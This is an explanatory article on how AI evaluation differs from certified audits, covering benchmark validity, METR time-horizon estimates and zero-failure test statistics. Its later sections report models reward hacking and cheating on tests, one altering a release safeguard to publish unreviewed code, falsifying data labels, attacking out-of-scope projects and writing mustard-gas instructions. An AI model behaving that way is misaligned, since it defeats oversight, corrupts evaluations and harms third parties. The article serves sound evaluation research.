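# AI evaluation research and the authority to audit or certify

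## What separates a test from an audit or a certificate

AI evaluation is the study of what an AI system can do, how it behaves and how it fails. Researchers run a model on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. They also attack the model to provoke harmful behaviour, which is called red-teaming, and write risk assessments of what the results could mean in use. Companies, universities, non-profit groups and government institutes all do this work, and nobody needs a licence to evaluate a publicly available model.

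Auditing and certification are older trades than AI evaluation, and they produce something different, a statement that strangers rely on. A bank lends against audited accounts, and a shop stocks an appliance because it carries a safety mark. The statement's authority comes from the arrangements around it, mainly written requirements, recognised bodies and penalties for getting it wrong. AI has only some of these arrangements, yet people use "evaluation", "assessment" and "audit" interchangeably.

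### The vocabulary

For AI, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers the fullest set of definitions. Evaluation is any activity that measures or characterises a property of an AI system or of the organisation running it. Verification checks whether a claim is true, such as a stated figure for the computing power used in training. Assessment covers both. An audit is a narrower activity in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's records, technology and claims, and concludes whether the claims are accurate or the applicable standards are met. The audit gives people who never saw the evidence assurance, meaning a degree of justified confidence, which *Frontier AI Auditing* grades in four AI Assurance Levels.

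The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) maintain the testing and certification industry's vocabulary. The basic text is *Conformity assessment* (2020), also known as ISO/IEC 17000, which they confirmed as current in 2025. It defines testing as determining a characteristic of an object by a set procedure. An audit assesses how far the object fulfils specified requirements, called the audit's criteria, which must be defined before the audit starts.

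ISO/IEC also separates verification, which concerns past events and existing results, from validation, which concerns an intended future use. An examiner can verify a developer's claim about how often a model refused dangerous requests in last month's test, but a claim that the model will be safe in a hospital needs validation, which confirms only that the claim is plausible.

Once a body has decided that an object meets the requirements, it can issue a statement saying so. The statement is a declaration if the maker issues it about its own product, and a certification if it comes from a third party, a body independent of the provider and with no interest as a user. Accreditation is a third party's formal statement that a laboratory or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in a stated task. ISO/IEC 17025 applies to testing laboratories, ISO/IEC 17065 to product certifiers, and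 ISO/IEC 17021 to certifiers of management systems, the policies and procedures by which an organisation runs itself. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, falls into this last group.

An outside examiner is not necessarily a third party. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, an external body that acts on the provider's behalf and under its control performs a first-party activity, as if the provider had done the work itself. Brundage and colleagues report that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information. Whether that influence amounts to control depends on the contract.

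### An electric kettle, from standard to withdrawal

A kettle can scald, shock or start a fire, and the buyer cannot check for these dangers in the shop. The process that replaces the buyer's own inspection starts with a safety standard written by technical committees. IECEx's *Check List for Certification Bodies* (2014), an IEC working document that reproduces the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17065, requires certifiers to judge products against such standards. If a clause is unclear, impartial and technically competent people must explain it. If the standard itself is flawed, its committee is responsible for fixing it through an interpretation or a new edition. The fix does not apply to kettles already certified. According to IECEE's *Frequently asked questions*, a page from the IEC system through which certifiers in different countries accept one another's results on electrical goods, certification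 to the older edition stays valid as long as the product does not change.

A laboratory then tests samples of the kettle. Its standing comes from accreditation or a comparable check by its peers. Each EU member state has one national accreditation body, according to European Accreditation, the association of such bodies in Europe. In the IEC system, fellow members assess each laboratory and certifier, as IECEE's *Taking conformity assessment further* (2019) explains. A laboratory that does bad work can lose its standing. UKAS, the British accreditation body, usually suspends accreditation for up to three months, exceptionally for up to nine, and withdraws it in cases beyond that, according to its *Sanctions*.

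The laboratory produces a test report. IECEE has a four-stage programme that allows tests at the manufacturer's own facility. At the strictest stage, laboratory staff or a qualified representative carry out every test, and at the loosest, an outsider witnesses selected parts of selected tests. But the report alone does not give permission to rely on the kettle. Australia's electrical safety scheme (EESS) requires every test report from the IEC system to come with a certificate from a national certification body, according to its *Guidance document IECEE CB test report acceptance* (2026).

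Issuing that certificate is a separate decision, and under the rules in the IECEx checklist, whoever makes it must have taken no part in the testing. The certifier must be a legal entity that can be held legally responsible for its certification work, with insurance or reserves to cover its liabilities. It may not design, manufacture or distribute the kettle, or sell consultancy to its clients. If it contracts out the testing or uses a report that predates the application, it must take responsibility for the results, including any errors the laboratory made.

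A certificate states its scope, which can be narrow. For example, IECEE allows a certificate for a laser product to state that it covers only laser radiation hazards. A reader who thinks that certificate covers the whole device has misread it, through no fault of the certifier.

The UL mark, from the American testing organisation Underwriters Laboratories, appears on 22 billion products a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. The similar-looking CE marking on a kettle in a European shop is the manufacturer's own declaration, and IECEE stresses that it is not a certification mark. The manufacturer must still test against recognised standards, keep the technical file and accept legal responsibility. For high-risk products, an accredited outside body must also review the design and perform tests. The manufacturer alone is responsible for a kettle with a plain CE marking, whereas a certification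 mark also makes the certifier responsible for its statement about the kettle.

Because production continues after the certificate is issued, the certifier keeps checking the product. These repeated checks are called surveillance, and the IECEx rules require them where a mark goes on products in continuing production. The maker must report without delay any change that could affect conformity, such as a modified design or a new production site. When a check finds a fault, the certifier can impose conditions, reduce the certificate's scope, suspend it or withdraw it. After suspension or withdrawal, the maker has to stop advertising the kettle as certified. Under its procedure for management-system certificates, the certification company DNV normally suspends first and withdraws if the client does not fix the problem in time, with a right of appeal. Public authorities also spot-check goods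 on sale and can order recalls or fines whatever the certifier thinks.

### The same chain for an AI model

The right-hand column below draws on Brundage and colleagues' survey of how outsiders assessed the most capable AI models as of December 2025.

| Step | Electric kettle | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Written requirements | Published safety standard | Nascent standards; often the developer's own policy |
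| Proof of the tester's competence | Accreditation or peer assessment | No accreditation programme, only a proposal for one |
| Test report | Report on samples, in a recognised format | System card or evaluator's report, often without details of method |
| Decision | Certifier's staff who did no testing | The developer's own decision to release |
| Public statement | Certificate or mark with a stated scope | None beyond the report |
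| Surveillance | Periodic checks, duty to report changes | One-off snapshots; updates often ship without new outside access |
| Withdrawal | Suspension, withdrawal, recall | No certificate to withdraw |
| Who answers for an error | Maker, laboratory and certifier, each for its part | Terms in confidential contracts that outsiders rarely see |

AI evaluation resembles auditing and certification up to the test report, but less so after it. There were exceptions by late 2025. The non-profit evaluator METR had reviewed a report that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wrote about the risk of sabotage by its own systems. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits at the lowest of their assurance levels, but they also write that frontier AI auditing in their full sense does not yet exist.

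Copying the kettle's chain would not be straightforward, because a kettle is finished when it leaves the factory, while developers keep adjusting a model and the software around it. According to the same authors, an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. A model is also a component of other products. IECEE refused to let certifiers issue a certificate for a blood-pressure module that other firms build into patient monitors and dialysis machines, reasoning that a typical component is incomplete and cannot meet all the applicable requirements. By that logic, a certificate for a bare language model would provide little information about the medical chatbot that a hospital builds on it.

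### Where the authority comes from

Removing one part of the kettle's chain at a time shows which features give it authority. Without criteria fixed beforehand, the laboratory would still have measurements, but nobody could say whether the kettle passed. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration likewise concluded that an AI evaluation presented as an audit needs criteria for both the audit and the auditor.

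Without competence or independence, the chain keeps its form but loses its value. The best-known case is in aviation, where Brundage and colleagues note that the US regulator had delegated so much that Boeing self-certified 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) make a milder version of the point about AI, that internal audits help developers improve their systems but outsiders do not regard them as credible, partly because they seldom see the results.

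A competent and independent body can still fail if it lacks access. The kettle maker must give the certifier access to its documents, records, equipment, premises, staff and subcontractors. Most outside evaluators of AI models in 2025 could only send prompts and read the replies, as an ordinary user does. That can reveal a fault, but it is a poor basis for concluding that a company's safeguards work as the company describes.

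The decision must also have consequences. A manufacturer whose kettle lacks the right certification loses access to shops, insurers or whole markets, which is why manufacturers submit to the process. A poor evaluation result for an AI model has such consequences only if the developer, a customer or a government has bound itself to act on it.

Accountability for mistakes is the hardest feature to pin down. An ISO/IEC statement of conformity itself gives no contractual or legal guarantee, so liability has to come from the contract, the certification scheme or the law. One respondent to NTIA argued that if auditors can be liable for false assurance, as financial auditors are, AI audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. But many things people want to know about an AI system have no yes-or-no answer, so severe penalties for error may produce very reliable audits that cover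 only narrow questions.

These features give people who cannot judge the underlying study themselves a reason to act on a statement, and someone to hold responsible if it proves wrong. They do not make the statement true, and a careful university study with no official standing may describe a model better than a certificate does.

### How loosely AI research uses the word "audit"

Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, indicate how far work called AI auditing is from this. They gathered 4,259 documents, nearly all from six academic databases, and kept the 58 that treated system integration as central, meaning how an AI system's parts work together and with their surroundings. A document qualified if it proposed, conducted, supported or reviewed something it described as an audit; they did not impose their own definition.

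About two thirds of the 58 documents proposed a method instead of applying one. Together they contained more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities, from accuracy to trust. Fewer than half used the word "auditor", and most of those did not specify what position or qualifications the auditor should have. At most two documents (under 5%) referred to an established standard or certification.

Davis and colleagues compared the set with three conditions that they took from aerospace:

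- The auditor is independent and external.
- The process is systematic and traceable, and follows a standard or certification framework.
- The evidence comes from the same level as the possible fault, so that a fault of the whole system calls for a test of the whole system.

The documents met the condition on evidence mostly because the reviewers had selected for system-level work. They did not meet the other two. Nearly three quarters took an internal approach, often because only insiders had the necessary data and model access. The reviewers conclude that these audits look more like evaluations than formal audits.

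That verdict depends partly on which definition of an audit one uses. Under the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a company can audit itself, so an internal AI evaluation can be called an audit, but the requirements must exist before the audit begins. A research team can satisfy that rule with its own criteria, but a buyer or regulator cannot compare the results of two teams that each use private criteria. The near-absence of shared standards is therefore the more damaging finding.

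The figures cover only part of the field. The review's 58 documents exclude those on AI audits without an integration focus, and they probably under-represent industry practice because the review relied on academic databases. The searches ended in November 2024 and the review appeared in August 2026, so it misses almost two years of work on AI auditing.

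## What an evaluation score can support

The test report is the last step at which AI evaluation and kettle certification look alike, and it usually gives the result as a number. People who use the report rely on a claim that somebody has drawn from that number, and the claim can go far beyond what was tested. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) gives the example of a system that solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. A reader may fairly conclude from the 75% score that the system is proficient in competition algebra. The claim that it has human-level mathematical reasoning is much bolder, because human reasoning also involves common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking, which olympiad problems hardly test.

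A reader can take a score in three ways:

- as an order: model A does better than model B;
- as a level: model A succeeds 80% of the time;
- as evidence of a construct, an abstract property that nobody can measure directly, such as competence or safety.

Certification usually requires evidence that a product reaches a set level or has a particular property. A kettle standard, for example, sets limits that every kettle must meet, and a kettle outside those limits fails even if all its competitors are worse. Researchers developed AI benchmarks mainly to compare methods, which only requires ranking them.

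### Old models on a fresh test

ImageNet, a benchmark in which a model names the object in a photograph, provides the clearest evidence that models can keep their ranking on new data even when their scores do not hold up. By 2019 researchers had competed on the same test images for almost a decade, so their models might have adapted to those particular images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images. They followed the original procedure closely, taking photographs from the same website and a similar upload period and giving crowd workers the original labelling instructions. They also built a new set of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10, another image benchmark.

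Every model scored lower on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, yet the rankings hardly moved. On ImageNet the former leader came third with 72.2%, down from 82.9%, and the former number four came first. ResNet-152, a widely used model, stayed in 21st place. A straight line describes the relation between the two ImageNet scores well:

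new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 percentage points

ResNet-152 had scored 78.3% on the old images. The formula predicts 66.7% on the new ones, and the model scored 67.0%.

Recht and colleagues conclude that scores dropped because the new images were slightly harder. When they built a test from only the easiest candidate images, they recovered the original scores almost exactly. Chance cannot explain the drop, because with 10,000 images it accounts for only about one point either way. Adaptation to the old images does not fit the pattern either, because the later models had been tuned the most against the old test and should have lost the most, but the slope of 1.11 means that models with higher scores lost less.

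All this matters to a certifier, though a researcher choosing between two methods could ignore it. With a pass mark of 75%, the same ResNet-152 model would have passed on the old images and failed on the new ones, even though both sets came from nearly the same procedure.

### Guiding progress and certifying readiness

The Stanford computer scientist Koyejo builds on this difference between order and level in *Compass and certificate*. He argues that critics who call benchmarks broken and researchers who defend them are both right, because they have different uses in mind. A developer needs to know whether the latest change improved the model, so an unreliable level does little harm as long as the direction is right. Someone deciding whether the model is ready for use needs the level itself to be reliable.

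Koyejo takes the distinction from Michael Scriven, who in 1967 separated formative from summative evaluation. Formative evaluation happens during development to improve the thing under test, as when a publisher tries out a draft textbook on one class in order to revise it. Summative evaluation happens at the end to judge whether the thing works, as when a ministry decides whether to buy the finished book.

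Problems arise when people reuse a score for a different purpose without new evidence. For example, a customer may treat first place on a public ranking as proof that a system is fit for a particular job, or a developer may turn an internal progress score into a pass mark for release.

Mistakes with formative and summative scores also harm different people. A developer who misreads a formative score wastes a training run, but if an unready system passes a summative evaluation, the harm falls on users who had no part in the measurement. Companies that buy AI can run a pilot before they commit, but regulators often can't, and they face developers who optimise against whatever threshold the rules set.

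Koyejo does not claim that rankings are safe. He treats the ImageNet result as proof that an order can survive, and only for one kind of change, a fresh and harder sample of the same task. He lists several ways in which rankings break:

- Some families of models train more than others on material that resembles the test.
- AI agents can earn points through reward hacking, which means finding a shortcut instead of doing the task.
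- Bugs in the tasks can reshuffle the order.
- Scores bunch together near the top. Close to half of widely used benchmarks no longer separate the leading models, according to a 2026 study that Koyejo cites.

So even the modest statement that one model beats another needs support, though of a different kind from a certificate.

Practitioners appear to have reached a similar position without the theory. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed people in the United States, eight in research, eight in product work and three in policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models. In academic research a better score was usually good enough, and one interviewee said that a paper that doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. But people in product and policy mostly found benchmarks inadequate for substantive decisions, even benchmarks they had built themselves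 for a specific task. One developer had never seen anybody launch or hold back a product because of a benchmark. A policy researcher explained that policy requires knowing a model's absolute capabilities, while benchmarks mostly show how models compare.

A low benchmark score could stop a model's development, but a high score did not guarantee its release. Benchmarks are therefore useful for screening, much as ecologists use water-quality benchmarks to set aside negligible hazards before investigating the rest.

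The interviewees who trusted benchmarks most worked in fields where the metric closely matches what users care about. In speech recognition, for example, the standard metric is the share of words the system gets wrong. The interviews, from September 2024, show that some people who build benchmarks would not rely on them alone to release a product. There were nineteen interviews, only three of them in policy, so they cannot establish how common these views are.

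### One claim and five kinds of validity

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use, so a test can be valid for one claim and not for another. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers based on work by Salaudeen and colleagues, reduces the assessment of validity to three questions: what exactly is the claim, what did the test measure, and do the two match?

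The guide's main example is GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts wrote to be hard even for people with a search engine. Anthropic has described Claude as capable of graduate-level reasoning, and developers often cite GPQA scores as evidence for such claims. The table summarizes Salaudeen and colleagues' analysis of the support the original GPQA paper provides for a claim like this.

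| Kind of validity | Question | GPQA as evidence of general reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover everything relevant? | Experts chose the questions, but only in three sciences, and some topics may be missing |
| Criterion | Does the score match or predict a result that people already trust? | Human experts' scores offer a comparison; there is no check against real graduate exams or later performance |
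| Construct | Does the test capture reasoning, all of it and nothing else? | Memory and subject knowledge may produce many of the right answers |
| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | No comparison with other science tests or question formats |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the score? | Employers might replace staff with a system that is good only at structured questions |

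For a reasoning test to have construct validity, it should reflect the component skills of reasoning, its scores should rise and fall with those of other reasoning tests, and its scores should not simply track something else, such as memory. The GPQA paper does not settle whether GPQA meets any of these conditions.

A score supports a narrower claim much better. If a developer says only that the model answers graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these three sciences, the test directly measures what the developer claims. The developer then mainly has to show that the questions cover the field and, if the model will work under other conditions, that the result carries over. Salaudeen and colleagues call such a directly measurable property a "criterion", a different sense of the word from the criteria of an audit.

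The further a claim goes beyond what a test measures, the more steps it needs, each with its own evidence. Suppose a company cites its model's GPQA score as evidence that the model can diagnose patients. The company has to show that GPQA measures scientific reasoning, that scientific reasoning overlaps with medical reasoning, and that medical reasoning produces correct diagnoses. Psychologists have spent decades studying how human abilities relate to one another and to test results. There is no comparable body of findings for AI, so the link between scientific and medical reasoning is mostly guesswork.

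Salaudeen and colleagues take from the education researchers Lissitz and Samuelsen a way to use a score without knowing which ability it measures. If olympiad scores reliably predict accuracy on textbook algebra, they are useful for that purpose. A company could likewise compare benchmark scores with correct diagnoses in actual clinics, without having to show that the benchmark measures medical reasoning. This suits auditing, because an auditor can check a predicted rate of correct diagnoses but not "medical reasoning".

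Evaluators can establish criterion validity only where a trusted outcome exists to compare scores against, and for some of the gravest risks there is none. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applied the same framework to tests of whether AI systems might escape human control. It left out criterion validity because the properties in question have no established gold standard. Evaluators in that area have to argue from construct validity, which is harder.

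Setting a pass mark requires a further judgement. Salaudeen and colleagues note that even a perfect measurement can lead to an invalid claim if the threshold does not suit the use. They recommend that decision-makers set in advance how much risk they will accept and ask for stronger evidence where errors do more harm. They would require independent replication for a claim about medical triage, for example, but not for one about puzzle games.

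### How far a level can move

A level also depends on choices that evaluators make after picking the questions. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates an often-quoted figure called a time horizon. METR uses more than a hundred software tasks. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and takes an average of their successful times as the length of each task. It then runs the AI model on every task six times and fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

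The hours in a model's horizon are human working time, and the model is usually several times faster on tasks it completes. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean, as readers often assume, that the model can work alone for two hours. Its chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

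A time horizon estimate can depend on whether successes obtained by reward hacking are counted. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), GPT-5.4's successes when METR first tested it corresponded to a horizon of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of those successes came from reward hacking, and excluding them lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

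A more extreme case came in June 2026, when METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness (the prompts, tools and control software around the model). In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Under METR's standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, the estimate was 11.3 hours. Counting those attempts as successes raised it above 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was so wide because little data remained for the long tasks.

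None of these treatments is neutral. The 11.3-hour figure is too low if the model could have solved the tasks without shortcuts, and the 270-hour figure credits it with work it never did. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models on software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion may well be right, but a reader who saw only the headline figure would not know how little of it came from METR's own test.

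The harness can matter as much as the scoring rule. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that puts a model into interactive environments without stating the rules or the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It reported a score of 62.7% under the foundation's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the same model scored 99.9% under OpenAI's harness. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, featured the higher figure in its opening paragraph.

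The pattern continued with the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. Faisal (2026) noted in *ARC Prize 2026* that it reached 100% only with a specially adapted setup. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, 7.6 points more than GPT-6 Astra. Changing the setup raised the score by 37.2 points for GPT-6 Astra and 29.7 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Both sets of scores are correct. The adapted setup indicates what a customer might achieve with the developer's own tools, and the standard setup is fairer for comparing models from different companies. Comparing one company's adapted score with another's standard score partly measures the difference between the harnesses.

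Neither setup settles whether the model has artificial general intelligence (AGI), despite the benchmark's name. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) called the result impressive but not proof of AGI, and expected the model to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. In Salaudeen and colleagues' terms, his objection concerns construct and external validity, and a higher score on the same test would not answer it.

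### From the test to the world

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and usually have results that a program can check. METR compares the models it tests with capable people who know nothing about the project, not with experienced staff. It also found that models perform substantially worse when evaluators judge their work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it.

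*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), METR's next update, added longer and more open-ended tasks. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. Results were weaker on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A 27-hour horizon therefore supports a claim about checkable technical work, but the weaker results on judgement tasks are evidence against extending that claim to research in general.

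Hardy and colleagues cite a study of five AI tools in a US hospital, none of which met the expectations set by its accuracy on expert-labelled data.

The most direct way to close the gap is to test people at work with and without the AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. For people asking whether AI makes dangerous biology easier, the trial is more relevant than a written biology benchmark because it measured whether beginners could turn AI help into finished laboratory work, rather than whether a model could produce correct text.

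The trial cannot show that the models of late 2026 give novices no help. Its result was not statistically significant, but a trial of 153 people could have missed a small effect. The models tested were also more than half a year old when the results appeared, and much stronger ones have followed.

A randomised trial can also use a measure that doesn't capture what it is meant to. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two common faults. Researchers may record only the part of the work that AI makes easier, or graders may reward AI's fluent, wordy text. A trial with either fault could show higher scores with AI without providing reliable evidence of whether people had become better at the job.

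### What a report has to state

Many of these problems are visible to a reader only if the evaluator reports them. OpenAI's playbook, published in May 2026, asks evaluators to begin with the kind of claim they want to support, because each kind needs a different setup:

- A claim about the most that a system can do needs the strongest setup that a capable user would reasonably have, including tools and budget.
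- A claim that one system outperforms another needs the same tasks, scoring and budget for both, with either a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen beforehand.
- A claim that safeguards hold needs the strongest credible attack by the kind of adversary in question.

The report should identify the tasks, the exact version and settings of the system, the harness, and the budget in attempts, time and money. If performance was still rising when the budget ran out, the report should state that the score is a lower bound.

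OpenAI also wants evaluators to explain how they looked for distortions and how confirmed cases changed the score. Apart from reward hacking, its list includes:

- refusals that hide what a model can do;
- contamination, where the model has seen the answers in training or can look them up;
- broken tasks, which nobody could solve or which the scorer marks wrongly;
- deliberate underperformance by a model that recognises the test.

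METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol meets much of this standard. It gives all three estimates, describes the cheating and explains why METR trusts none of the figures.

The playbook is sensible on method, but OpenAI also makes the models that the evaluators test. OpenAI asks them to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own software for AI agents, on the grounds that customers are likely to use it. The playbook's list of required details covers the test thoroughly but omits the relationship between the evaluator and the developer, including who chose the evaluator and who paid.

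*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fills that gap with a proposed standard summary of who the evaluators are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were selected and paid, and who reviewed the work. Evaluators should also justify their choices and declare their assumptions and limitations. The paper uses "audit" for any formalised evaluation of a model, which is looser than ISO/IEC's definition.

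Staufer and colleagues measured how far practice fell short by scoring 20 reports on leading AI models, published between 2023 and early 2025, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports scored highest on stating limitations, averaging 1.30. They averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators had tested and 1.15 on how they had tested it. The average was 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection and payment, where no report earned full marks. Twelve of the 20 said something about the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background.

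These scores measure disclosure, not quality. A report that admitted and justified having no outside review could earn full marks for that item. The sample is also older than the playbook and the METR reports of 2026, so it is a poor guide to current practice. Still, the lowest-scoring items were the ones an outsider needs to judge independence, which is required for an audit, not just for a good test.

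Efforts to merge such advice into a common standard are under way. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 730 recommendations from 52 studies and grouped them into five parts, from the design of an evaluation to its publication. Even the definition of an evaluation varied across the studies, from a narrow performance test to an assessment of risks to society. The review also cites a reminder from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that evaluators should acknowledge the fundamental limits of measurement.

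*Evaluation Cards* does not cover tests of AI agents, which use tools over many steps, because best practice for such tests was only beginning to form. According to OpenAI, the choice of harness matters most for these systems.

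## What a passed test can and cannot rule out

Certifying something dangerous usually means claiming that it fails rarely enough. To support that claim, testers run the system many times and count the failures. If they see none, the true failure rate may still be above zero, but they can calculate the highest rate that remains plausible. That calculation relies on assumptions that often don't hold for an AI model, though they roughly hold for a kettle on a test bench.

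### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that a system fails on each trial with the same probability p, and that no trial affects another. The chance of passing one trial is 1 − p, so the chance of passing n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. At the usual 95% confidence level, testers look for the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

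p ≈ 3 / n

If a system passes n trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.3%. A system with that failure rate would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses, yet it would have a one-in-twenty chance of passing the 1,000-trial test. To show with the same confidence that a system fails less than once in a million uses, testers need about three million clean trials.

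The bound is the highest failure rate that the test leaves plausible, not an estimate of the actual rate, which could be zero. At 99% confidence the bound rises to about 4.6/n, so testers need about 50% more trials than at 95% to establish the same bound. A single failure in 1,000 trials raises the 95% bound from 0.3% to about 0.47%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test on 54,218 coding tasks taken from the company's internal records. The model continued each task with simulated tools, and an automated monitor graded its actions. The monitor raised no flags at its highest severity level, which covers actions that are part of a broader plan against the intentions of the developer and user. By the rule of three, a rate of up to 55 such flags per million similar tasks is still plausible. At the next level down, the monitor raised 34 flags, or about 630 per million. In one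 of these cases, the model altered a safeguard on software releases so that it could publish unreviewed code.

### The same limit in aircraft and cars

Engineers ran into this problem decades before large AI models existed. A commonly quoted limit for airliners is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test flight software to a similar standard, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Such software would fail about once in ten billion hours, so waiting for a single failure would take 1.14 million years on one machine, or 114 years on 10,000 machines in parallel.

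Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also checked whether engineers could save time by fixing each bug they found and extrapolating the improvement. For one experimental program, the trend implied that engineers would have to fix 23 bugs before the software was good enough, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by another route. They asked what a person who starts with no opinion about a program should believe after watching it run without failure for T hours. The chance that it survives a further t hours is:

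T / (T + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. Establishing even odds that a program will run for a billion hours without failure therefore requires first observing it do so for a billion hours.

The alternative is to draw confidence from other evidence, such as the record of the team that wrote the program. Littlewood and Strigini show that a record adds less than people expect. If a development method has succeeded all n times it was used, a person without prior knowledge should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten good products out of ten, that chance is 11/12, so there is a one-in-twelve chance that the eleventh falls short. Even that figure holds only if the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a convincing way to measure similarity for software.

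In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars do no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and ordinary crashes are much more common, so a few million miles could be enough to test for them. The limit therefore mainly affects rare, severe failures, which are the ones people most want a certificate to cover.

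*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message on a system-safety mailing list, objects that nobody puts a car on the road without abundant precautions. It argues that the realistic question is how much the driving adds to people's existing confidence. That is a fair correction, but people need some basis for that prior confidence. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer needs a typical time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand, and so has to believe in the million hours almost from the start.

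Unlike car makers, AI developers can run many copies of a model at once. Three million short prompts may be affordable where three million flights are not. Butler and Finelli allowed for such cases. In their example, a system that receives one input a day, and that testers can check in a tenth of a second per input, would need only 1.3 years of testing for the one-in-a-billion standard. But somebody still has to judge whether each output was correct, which can take longer than producing it, and the trials help only if they resemble real use.

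### What the bound assumes

The rule of three holds under five conditions:

- The test cases are representative of the cases that will come up in use.
- The trials are independent of one another.
- The system does not change after the test.
- Nobody is searching for the inputs that make it fail.
- The system behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it.

Small changes in wording can make a set of AI test cases unrepresentative. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, but in none of another 20,000 runs where the prompt explained what harm false labels would cause. A tester who had seen only the second set would have calculated an upper bound of 0.015% on the falsification rate. The rate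 without that explanation was 0.17%, about eleven times higher.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found a larger effect in the same model. It placed Astra in simulations of hard cybersecurity challenges, where it sometimes attacked open-source projects that were not part of the task. This happened in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The rate a customer gets therefore depends on how they write their instructions.

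Test results can also depend on the medium. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4.6 operating a simulated desktop computer, it saw kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text-only conversations. In one case, the model used a spreadsheet to write out instructions for making mustard gas.

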